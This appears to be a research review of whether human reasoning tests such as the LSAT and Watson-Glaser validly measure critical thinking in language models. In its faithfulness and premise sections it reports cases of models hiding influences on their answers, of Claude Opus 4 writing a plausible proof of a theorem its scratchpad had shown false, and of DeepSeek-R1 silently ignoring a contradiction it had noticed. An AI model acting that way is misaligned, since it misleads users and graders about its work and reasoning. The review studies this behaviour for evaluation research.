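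A proof can also be valid even if people can't follow it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove, although the Lean version had no such gaps.

### Arguments in ordinary language

No comparable checker exists for a newspaper editorial or the memo in the Collegiate Learning Assessment. Someone would first have to translate the argument into a formal language, and the translation can go wrong. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, people had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by it. They could compare it with a precise definition, but a writer who claims that a parking ban would make streets "safer" does not provide one.

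The bus argument would be easy to translate, because its facts are precise and its conclusion either follows or doesn't. The library example is much harder, because judging whether the end of the fines was "probably" the main reason for the returns requires judging how likely the other explanations are. A sound inference also needs premises that people have good reason to accept. Unlike mathematicians, who agree on their axioms, people who disagree about a parking ban often disagree about the premises.

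Skill at formal proof might still carry over to everyday arguments, since both require noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. Researchers would have to test that prediction on everyday arguments.

Even within logic, a model may not hold its own proofs to the standard it applies when judging individual steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple logical language. The problems had no subject matter, so knowledge of the world could not help. The models often wrote a proof with an invalid step and then rejected the same step when shown it alone. Even the best models did this. A test that only has models judge whether a given inference is valid could therefore overestimate how well they avoid invalid inferences in their own arguments.

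Without a checker, people or other models have to judge the steps. On the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 matched the human verdicts 89.3% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Models were less reliable at judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Graders largely agree on what counts as a mistake in a mathematical proof, but they have less clear criteria for argumentative essays.

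### Grading LSAT traces option by option

The LSAT's official explanations, which give a verdict on each of the five options and the reason for it, fall between a formal checker and a grader's opinion. Ku used the explanations for the 209 questions on two older tests to grade the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, one of the two small models in the LSAT study. A trace earned one point for each option on which its verdict matched the official one, and a second point if it also gave the same reason. Ku divided the total by 10, so the maximum score was 1.

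Traces that led to right answers averaged 0.89, and traces that led to wrong answers averaged 0.47. The scoring method creates most of this difference, so it isn't strong evidence that better reasoning leads to better answers. A trace that ends in a wrong answer will normally have misjudged two options, the one it chose and the correct one. It loses all four points for them, so it can't score more than 0.6, however well it deals with the other three. If these traces had handled the other three options as well as the successful traces handled options in general, they would have averaged about 0.6 × 0.89 = 0.53. That leaves only 0.06 of the 0.42 difference to explain. A fairer comparison would exclude the two misjudged options.

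The average of 0.89 means that the successful traces matched the official reason for at least 3.9 of the five options on average. So when this small model got a question right, it could usually explain most of the options as well, although the figure depends on how lenient the grading was in counting two reasons as the same.

Ku then trained a copy of the model to predict the score from a question and a trace. The original model answered each of the 77 questions on the April 2025 test five times, and the copy chose the answer whose trace it rated highest.

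| Method | Logical reasoning (of 50) | Reading (of 27) | Total (of 77) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 26 | 14 | 40 | 51.9 |
| Most common of five answers | 25 | 18 | 43 | 55.8 |
| Answer with the highest-rated trace | 31 | 18 | 49 | 63.6 |

Choosing by trace got six more questions right than the majority vote, and the whole gain was in logical reasoning. Better reasoning should help most in that section, but the evidence is thin. Choosing by trace corrected nine of the vote's errors but missed three questions the vote got right. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Ku calls the results preliminary. They also come from a model that misses nearly half the questions, so they are weak evidence about models that miss only one or two.

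### Whether the trace reflects what decided the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A sound trace can be unfaithful. For example, someone might guess that bus 41 is not on route 9 because the answer to such questions is usually "no", and then work out a valid argument for that answer.

Researchers can't directly observe what determined a model's answer, so they add an influence of their own. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model chose. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint is that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to it, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

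*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that changed their answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its reasoning traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Most of these traces therefore omitted a hint that had helped decide the answer.

More recent results vary with where researchers look for the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared models' reasoning traces with the answers they gave to the user:

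| Model | Mentioned the hint in the trace (%) | Mentioned the hint in the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |

Someone who read only the answers would almost never learn that a hint had influenced them. This matters for critical-thinking tests because graders often see only the answers. Of the eight models in Ku's study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give users only a summary of the reasoning trace.

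The figures also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods to classify traces as faithful or unfaithful, which gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion or to an earlier answer. Comparing these rates with the 25% and 39% from 2025 doesn't show that models have become more faithful, because the models and the scoring were different.

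*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good reason for it. A trace that gives only that reason is incomplete but not false. A model might also mention a hint that had no effect on it. The objection is fair, so the percentages don't measure how often traces are made up. But readers still can't tell from an incomplete trace whether the model would have given the same answer without the professor's opinion.

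These experiments show that a plausible trace can omit an important influence. They relied on planted hints, which LSAT questions don't contain, so they don't show that models' LSAT traces are unfaithful. On a real test, the omitted influence might be the wording of an option or the memory of a similar question. Some answers may not depend on a trace, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 still got most logical-reasoning questions right with the trace switched off.

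### People's explanations

People can also be wrong about why they chose an answer. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. The shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

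An unfaithful reasoning trace does not by itself make a model's score invalid. If a score counted only when the test taker's explanation was faithful, many human scores would not count either. Employers who use the Watson-Glaser, for example, don't ask for explanations at all.

Some of the explanations that Norris and King collected from students may also have been constructed after the fact, but that doesn't make a model's traces more trustworthy. Test-makers know a good deal about how people usually go wrong, but they have much less reason to assume that a model's explanations fail in the same ways.

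How much faithfulness matters also depends on what the score is used for. Critical thinking includes giving good reasons for a judgment, and a model that writes a sound argument has done that even if it chose its answer first. A lawyer who can check the argument may not care whether it produced the answer, but someone who wants to predict when the model will fail needs to know what its answers depend on.

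Researchers can investigate this more directly in models than in people. They can change a step in the trace, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. In the bus argument, they might change step 2 to "bus 41 is electric". If the model still answered "no", its answer might not have depended on the trace, or the model might have corrected the mistake. The steps it wrote next would help show which.

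## Whether test items relate to each other in models as they do in people

People who do well on some of the Watson-Glaser's 40 items tend to do well on the others, so the publisher can treat a total score, such as 28, as a measure of one ability. The items might relate to each other differently in language models. A person and a model with the same total could then differ in the ability the test is meant to measure, even if both gave a sound argument for every answer.

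### An item as an equation

Psychologists often describe the relation between an item and an ability with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on the item, and ξ (xi) is the test taker's level of the ability, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ, is how much the expected score rises when the ability rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, so a higher intercept means an easier item. The error term, ε, covers everything else that affects the score, such as slips and lucky guesses.

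Measurement invariance means that the relation between ability and score is the same in both groups. Sühr and colleagues use a definition from 1993 by the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. Invariance requires that knowing whether a test taker is a person or a model doesn't help us predict its score once we know its ability. Models could outscore people on every item without violating invariance if their greater ability explained the whole difference.

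Suppose a test has two items, each worth 10 points. Both ask for the flaw in an argument, one on a much-debated topic and the other on an obscure topic. In people, both scores depend on reasoning. Language models have read so much about the debated topic that they get 9 points on that item however well they reason. The table leaves out ε and measures ability in standard deviations from the human average.

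| | Debated topic | Obscure topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any person | 5 + 2ξ | 5 + 2ξ | 10 + 4ξ |
| Any model | 9 | 5 + 2ξ | 14 + 2ξ |
| A person with ξ = 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| A model with ξ = 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The person and the model both score 14, but the person's reasoning ability is one standard deviation above the human average, while the model's is only average. Two more points would indicate a gain in ability of half a standard deviation for the person and a full standard deviation for the model.

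### How to test for invariance

Because ξ is hidden, researchers estimate loadings and intercepts from how the answers of many test takers vary together. In confirmatory factor analysis, they state in advance which items depend on which ability and fit that model to both groups. They then require equal loadings across the groups, and after that equal intercepts as well. If either requirement makes the fit significantly worse, they reject that form of invariance. They must also assume that at least one item works the same way in both groups, to put the groups' abilities on a common scale.

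Equal loadings would be enough to compare differences, such as whether two models differ more in reasoning than two people do. Giving a model a human percentile also requires equal intercepts, because a percentile compares levels.

If scores mean the same for models as for people, both loadings and intercepts should at least roughly match. Critics who think human tests don't transfer to models would expect many loadings and intercepts to differ, because test-makers chose the items for how they work in people. People who want separate evidence for each interpretation of the scores needn't predict either result. If they found equal loadings but unequal intercepts, for example, they might conclude that the test can rank models by reasoning but can't place them among law school applicants.

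### What counts as a population of models

Loadings describe how scores vary across test takers, so researchers can't estimate them from one set of answers. In human studies they test a few hundred people, but it isn't clear what counts as an individual test taker when the subjects are language models.

Some researchers give one model the same test many times, but this is more like one person retaking a test than a group of people taking it. Others tell the model to answer as various invented people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that one study using this second method found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. They caution that such a result may depend on which invented people the researchers chose.

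Role-play suits ability tests even less, because a model playing a weak student has to imitate mistakes. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), researchers told models to answer science questions at different levels of ability. GPT-4 was worse than the older GPT-3.5 at making its accuracy rise with the assigned level.

The remaining option is to treat each model as one individual. This is closest to how people use test scores, but many models are close relatives. Suppose a sample has 4,000 models that developers made from 20 originals, with 200 from each, and that the scores of models from the same original correlate at .5. For estimating an average, a standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

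4,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5) ≈ 40

Companies also tend to release only models that did well in internal tests. Jung and colleagues treated each of their 17 models as an individual but left out factor analysis, because they didn't know what a proper sample of models would be.

### Failures on personality questionnaires

Most of the direct evidence on invariance comes from personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 answered "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", a statement meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6%.

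All 100 runs came from one model, which weakens this comparison. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, its answers would differ between runs only by chance, and the runs would not differ in the trait the items are meant to measure. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, and the researchers had to drop them. They report that invariance also failed when they used invented people to create variation.

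A 2023 study summarized by Contreras found similar problems. Three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers did not form the five groups that people's answers do, even where internal consistency looked good. Invariance can also fail between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had several models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire on behalf of people, given their demographic details. In five comparisons between pairs of models, 17 to 22 items had significantly different loadings.

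These failures apply only partly to tests of ability. A habit of agreeing can distort a self-description, but an LSAT question has one correct answer and no statement to agree with. The closest equivalent is a preference for certain answer letters, which hardly affected the strong models in Ku's study.

The warning about internal consistency does apply to ability tests. A mixed group of weak and strong language models could easily match the Watson-Glaser's internal consistency of .83, because the strong models would do better on almost every item. Models' answers to a personality questionnaire may be too loosely related to form the human traits, but their scores on an ability test may all rise and fall together, making it impossible to separate reasoning from general quality.

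### A general factor across benchmarks

Studies of how ability scores relate in models have mostly used benchmark totals rather than answers to individual items. They look for factors, hidden variables that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. In people, one general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. They tried to group the leaderboard's tests by human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, including on-the-spot reasoning, mathematical knowledge and reading, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores instead fit a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation and a smaller factor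 that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. They concluded that the scores are better described as achievement than as intelligence.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether human abilities have the same structure in models, and the human structure fit the models' scores poorly. But the leaderboard's tests were not designed to separate those abilities, so the poor fit may reflect the tests as much as the models.

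In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

A strong general factor partly reflects which models are in the sample. If researchers tested people aged five to thirty, scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning would correlate strongly, because older people would do better at all three. Among models, release date has a similar effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77%.

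Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the general factor conceals specialized abilities. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's scores after the subtraction must add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −.25, whatever abilities the models have. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. For example, competition mathematics and the GPQA science questions still correlated at .59, which suggests that they share something besides the general factor, though with only 19 models this is tentative.

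Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did find a separate reasoning factor in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The three factors fit the data poorly, as one would expect with so few language models. The comparative fit index was .70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90.

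One of the 27 tasks used LSAT questions, and it was only weakly related to the reasoning factor. Its loading was .46 in one analysis, and it did not load on any factor in the other. A test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions had a loading of about 1 on reasoning in both. These were early models, and many may have done no better than chance on the LSAT questions, in which case their scores would hardly correlate with anything. Two tasks that Burnell and colleagues classified as deductive were also only weakly related to the reasoning factor. The researchers suggest that the factor mainly represents complex induction. If so, it is a poor match for a test like the Watson-Glaser, which requires both induction and deduction.

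When a general factor dominates, scores on a critical-thinking test may correlate almost as strongly with recall of facts as with other tests of argument. This makes it harder for the test to show the discriminant validity that Freiesleben's procedure requires.

### Separating size from capability

Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so the general factor might measure little more than size. Ryan Kearns examined this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logical deduction and spotting formal fallacies.

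In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. A model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. More than half of the differences had another source, so Kearns goes somewhat too far in regarding the factor as a stand-in for size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48, so the tasks still had a good deal in common.

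The factor could still be an ability even if it is linked to model size, since larger models may score higher because they reason better. Children's reasoning scores also rise with age, which doesn't mean that the tests measure only age.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes to ordinary factor analysis. Size influences the capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and each task keeps its own error term for quirks such as odd wording:

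B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects each capability, L contains the loadings, and E is the error. B′ is the table of scores after the other change, which corrects for guessing and for the ceiling. Apart from scaling constants, each score B becomes

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

where c is the score from pure guessing. On a task with two options, c is 0.5. A rise from 95% to 98% then counts about four times as much as a rise from 75% to 78%, because progress near the maximum is harder.

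The table compares the ordinary analysis with versions that include one or both changes. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower values are better.

| Version | Shared variation explained by the largest factors (%) | Differences on each factor explained by size (%) | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72, 16 | 47, 42 | .088 |
| Corrected scores only | 41, 37, 14 | 53, 37, 39 | .062 |
| Corrected scores and size | 41, 36, 14 | 38, 55, 42 | .068 |

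The dominant factor disappears in Kearns's model, but the correction to the scores seems to be responsible, since the version without size divides the variation almost identically. The factors in the full model still depend heavily on size, so they don't measure capability independently of it. Knowing a language model's size does help to explain its scores, since including size improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better).

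Kearns also tested whether capabilities estimated from 18 tasks could predict models' scores on the remaining task, repeating this for each of the 19 tasks. Kearns calibrated the predictions on 80% of the models and tested them on the other 20%, which were the top models. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task, working out when someone was free to do something. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is good evidence that the scores contain information about capability that size doesn't.

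### People and models on the same questions

No published study appears to have fitted the same factor model to the item-by-item answers of both people and language models on a critical-thinking test, or on a logical-reasoning test such as the LSAT. Nobody therefore knows whether these tests' items are invariant between people and models.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of reasoning test. In *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022), people and early language models judged how two sentences were related, such as whether "The dog is not on the mat" contradicts "The dog is on the mat". The models' answers resembled people's on some types of item but did not predict how strongly people's answers to different items correlated. The same items can therefore be hard for both models and people without being related to each other in the same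 way. The models tested were far weaker than current ones.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and ten recent models three tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. In the memory test, participants search boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. The 11 people scored .90 on average without a record of their moves and .98 with one, so remembering was the hard part. The models always had the record, so forgetting would not explain a low score as it would in a person. Several models still scored near zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from an image.

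The researchers also compared which versions of the tasks were hardest for each test taker. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with correlations of .72 and .79. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. Stronger models may be becoming more like people in this way, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The comparison covers only difficulty, which corresponds to the intercepts, so it doesn't show whether the loadings match.

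A joint study of the LSAT would face a ceiling effect. If every strong model gets an item right, their scores on it don't vary, so researchers can't estimate its loading for those models. Researchers could include weaker models, but the loadings would then mostly describe those models. Harder items would work better for the strong models, as long as enough people could still get them right.

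## Whether models question faulty premises without being asked

Test takers know that they must judge every paragraph of the Ennis-Weir letter, and they know from the wording of many LSAT questions that an argument has a flaw. A high score on such a test shows that the taker has the skill to find flaws when told to look for them. Critical thinking also includes the disposition to look for flaws unprompted, which matters more outside tests, where flawed questions come without warning, often from people who don't know that anything is wrong.

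### Asking models to describe themselves

Psychologists usually measure disposition in people with questionnaires, such as the 75 statements of the California inventory. The answers show how people see themselves, which may differ from what they do. There is more reason to doubt a model's answers because, unlike a person, it usually has no record of its other conversations to draw on, and its developers may have trained it to describe itself in a certain way.

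Latif and colleagues gave o1-preview a computational thinking questionnaire from *A validity and reliability study of the computational thinking scales (CTS)* (Korkmaz, Cakir and Ozden, 2017). Respondents rate 29 statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model also took a 20-question test of algorithmic thinking that required it to solve problems.

| Measure | o1-preview | People |
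|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: critical thinking | 4.80 | 3.93 |
| Questionnaire: problem-solving | 1.00 | 3.68 |
| Questionnaire: all 29 statements | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| Algorithmic thinking test (of 20) | 20 | 14.63 (experts) |

The model's average of exactly 1.00 for problem solving, with no variation, means that it strongly disagreed with every statement in that area, although it gave itself at least 4.5 in the other four. Latif and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may struggle with messy real-world problems, but the statements most likely describe difficulties, such as having trouble working out a solution. If so, the model was claiming to be good at solving problems, and the scorer should count each 1 as a 5.

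Latif and colleagues don't give the questionnaire's wording or mention reversing any scores, and the overall score of 3.84 fits only if they counted the 1s without reversing them. A version of the scale in *Exploring Latent Profiles of Metacognition and Their Impact on Computational Thinking* has six problem-solving statements. If the 29-statement version also has six, reversing their scores would raise the overall score to (29 × 3.84 + 6 × 4) / 29 ≈ 4.67, well above the human average. The model's supposed weakness therefore probably comes from a scoring mistake.

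Correct scoring would not make the questionnaire a good guide to behaviour. In Contreras's June 2026 study of 25 models, self-descriptions hardly matched people's ratings of the models' replies. For deference, the trait closest to an uncritical disposition, defined as staying within the request and withholding judgment, the models' own scores correlated at −.10 with the human ratings. The raters didn't agree closely about deference, so even perfectly accurate self-descriptions would have correlated with their ratings at only about .55. With so few models, the 95% interval is also wide, from −.54 to .23. But the self-descriptions were also inconsistent across question formats. When Contreras replaced the statements with short scenarios and a choice of four responses, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the old one.

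### Questions with something missing

Researchers can avoid self-report by giving models flawed questions and observing how the models respond. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made mathematics problems unsolvable in several ways. For one set, they attached the question from one problem to the story from another, so a story about Paco's cookies ended with a question about how many pencils "she" has. For another, they removed a necessary number from each of 582 school problems. The table shows how often models pointed out that information was missing from the school problems, and how much they wrote.

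| Model | Noted the gap (%) | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, incomplete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.7 | 348 | 838 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5 | 156 | 103 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 212 | 202 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 1,226 | 3,246 |

Reasoning models wrote far more when a question lacked a necessary number, and often didn't tell the user it was missing. Asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 thought for several minutes and answered 2. It did much better on the mismatched stories, where it noted the problem 84.3% of the time.

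Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack genuine critical thinking, but o1 is a reasoning model and had the highest rate in the table. Comparing models from different companies also can't show what reasoning training does, because the models differ in many other ways.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison, using over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse.

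The researchers compared only two pairs of models, but they found a similar effect within the training of a third family, Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check, plausibly because such training consists of solvable problems, so a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has no answer.

### The same flaw with and without a warning

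The most direct way to separate disposition from skill is to give a model the same flawed problem twice, once with a warning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,200 mathematics problems in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German, but a later sentence gives the figure as 20%. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the share of each model's failures that disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to check the premises for errors.

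| Model | Reported the flaw unasked (%) | Reported it when told to check (%) | Reduction in misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 73 |

Of the 15 models in the study, o4-mini was second best when told to check for faulty premises and worst when not told. A critical-thinking test resembles telling the model to check, so it would have ranked o4-mini near the top and would not have shown that the model almost never objects unprompted.

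The unprompted rates may somewhat understate how well the models did. In a quarter of the problems, the flaw was in a worked solution, and the model then got a related question that didn't concern the mistake. A model that answered only the new question did what the user wanted, although a good tutor would have mentioned the mistake. Models also had to explain the flaw to get credit, so silently correcting it didn't count.

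### Newer models

Some of the same researchers tested more recent models in *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), which has 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, books, news and other things. In one request, a user wants a book with print larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 60.0% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. When models noticed a flaw, they usually identified its cause correctly, so the main difficulty was noticing it. They did worst on requests that left out necessary details. Some of those misses are debatable, since a good bookseller might answer a vague request with a suggestion instead of a question.

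Arena reports results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions in real technical vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, although Gemini had done slightly better on the recommendation requests. Rejecting nonsense and noticing missing information may be separate habits. The scoring may also contribute to the difference. A methodology critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark mixes up detecting nonsense with a style of refusing, because a model that points out a problem but still tries to help doesn't get full credit.

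Whether a model corrects a false claim also depends on what else the user asks it to do. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine writing tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus from 98.7% to 79.7%.

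These drops overstate the problem in ordinary use. The tasks included an instruction discouraging unsolicited comments, so models sometimes stayed silent because they were following it. Each claim also appeared in up to ten tasks, and a model seems to have been marked as failing on a claim if it went along with it in any of them. Still, a model's correcting a claim when the claim is presented alone is clearly poor evidence that it will do so during other work.

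### Whether an instruction closes the gap

Telling models to be critical helps a lot, but the best model in the study by Li and colleagues still missed over a fifth of the flaws. The instruction can also lead models to make criticisms that aren't useful.

In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) told 11 models to write three questions that a reader should raise before accepting an argument. A question counted as useful if its answer could undermine the argument. In their made-up example, someone who skipped sunscreen yesterday without getting burned tells a friend not to bother with it today. A useful question would be whether today's weather is similar. The test used real arguments from 34 passages of political debates and online discussions.

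On average, 56.65% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful. It relied heavily on one template, asking what evidence supports a claim, but was fairly good at choosing which claims to ask about. The scores are probably a little low, because graders gave no credit for useful questions that weren't on their list of known ones. Without scores from people on the same task, it is hard to say whether 56.65% is poor. But the models were prompted to criticize, so the lack of a disposition to do so can't explain their failures.

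An instruction may also change only the tone of a model's answer. In *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, several models called their conclusions "cautious" and "tentative" when asked for epistemic humility, but gave much the same answers.

Users also don't know which of their questions are flawed, so they have to apply the instruction to all of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are flawed, and the instruction raises the share of flaws a model reports from 11% to 57%, as it did for GPT-4o. The model would catch about 11 flaws instead of 2. If the instruction also raised the share of sound questions the model needlessly objects to from 1% to 5%, users would get 49 needless objections instead of 10, and some would soon stop reading the warnings.

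Li and colleagues did not test the instruction to check on sound problems, so their results don't show how many false alarms it causes. Kirichenko and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction for a whole conversation, to describe when a model should not answer. Models then abstained more often on unanswerable questions, and the share of their abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly.

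Without such an instruction, needless objections seem to be rare. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' devices refused only 0.7% of answerable questions but made up answers to 69.1% of questions with false premises. Developers could make such a model much more critical before false alarms became a serious nuisance.

### Weak reasoning or training to be helpful

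A model that doesn't mention a flaw may have missed it, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. Reasoning traces contain clear examples of models noticing a flaw and answering anyway. One of Li and colleagues' problems states that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, and also that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that the two statements conflict. It then decided to ignore the fraction and gave a total based on 182 yards, without telling the user about the conflict.

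In a more worrying case, Claude Opus 4 worked out in its scratchpad that a theorem could not be true, then wrote a plausible-looking proof of it, according to a passage from Anthropic's 2025 system card quoted in *System card* (Taucher, 2025). A grader who saw only the proof might have blamed poor mathematics, even though the model was good enough at mathematics to show that no proof existed.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* looked for the same thing inside a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The words of a false claim were about equally surprising to the model whether or not it went on to correct the claim. This is weak evidence that it recognized the error, since a sentence can be surprising without being false. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction that separated corrections from compliance, and it corrected 58.2% of the claims it had previously let pass.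 It received no new information about those claims, so it very probably already had the knowledge to correct them.

Missing skill also explains part of the failure. Every model in Li and colleagues' table missed between 22% and 43% of the flaws even when told to check. Models also reported flaws unprompted less often as the mathematics got harder, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest. This drop suggests missing skill because a model's politeness is unlikely to depend on the difficulty of the mathematics, though harder problems may also make a model focus more on finding an answer.

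Whether a model's failure to question a faulty premise counts against its critical thinking depends on the task. A translator who accurately translates a false sentence has not reasoned badly, and neither has a model that follows an instruction to leave out comments. But the dog owner's question has no sensible answer without the dog's weight, so a helpful assistant would ask for it. Training a model to be helpful is therefore a poor excuse for its silence in such cases, even if it is the cause.

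The best remedy depends on the cause. A standing instruction to look for flaws could make o4-mini a much better critic, because the model could already find most of them when told they might be there. The instruction would help much less with a model that can't find them even then.

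## Whether test scores predict reasoning in real use

A law firm that chooses a model by its LSAT score assumes that higher-scoring models do better legal work. How well scores predict the quality of that work is called criterion validity. Researchers have tested such predictions in people for decades, but no published study appears to have tested them in language models with the LSAT or a critical-thinking test. The evidence on models therefore comes from other tests.

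### What the scores predict in people

The table shows how strongly several tests correlate with outcomes in people. The LSAT figures come from LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026), and most of the others come from Butler's review, *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking* (2024).

| Test | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | First-year law grades, enrolled students | .42 |
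| LSAT | First-year law grades, estimate for all applicants | .60 |
| Watson-Glaser | Supervisors' ratings in several industries | .28 |
| Watson-Glaser | Supervisors' ratings at a government agency | .39 |
| Cornell | Student grades | .15 to .17 |
| Halpern | College grades | .35 |
| Halpern | Share of possible bad life events that happened | −.38 |

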